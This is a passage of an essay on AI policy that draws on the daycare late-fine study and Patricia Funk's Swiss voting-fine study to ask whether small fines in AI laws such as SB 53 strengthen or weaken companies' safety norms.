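When the centers dropped the fine twelve weeks later, parents kept arriving late at the higher rate. If AI laws worked the same way, codifying a norm and then repealing the law could leave less oversight than never legislating. A fine worth 40 minutes of revenue also looks small enough to fail as the daycare fine did.

However, small fines do not always have this effect. In *Is There an Expressive Function of Law?* (2007), Patricia Funk studied Swiss cantons that had fined people about a dollar for not voting. When cantons abolished the fine, turnout fell. A dollar alone is too little to change many people's minds, so the law had probably been supporting a sense of duty. Congress's limits on interrogation may have worked similarly by giving reluctant officials a reason to refuse.

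Neither study involved companies, which already treat many decisions as a matter of cost. Within companies, safety staff are the most likely to lose their motivation, but there is little evidence yet on whether they do. In its first year, SB 53 at least did not stop developers from doing more than it required. OpenAI promptly warned about Astra, and Anthropic delayed training.
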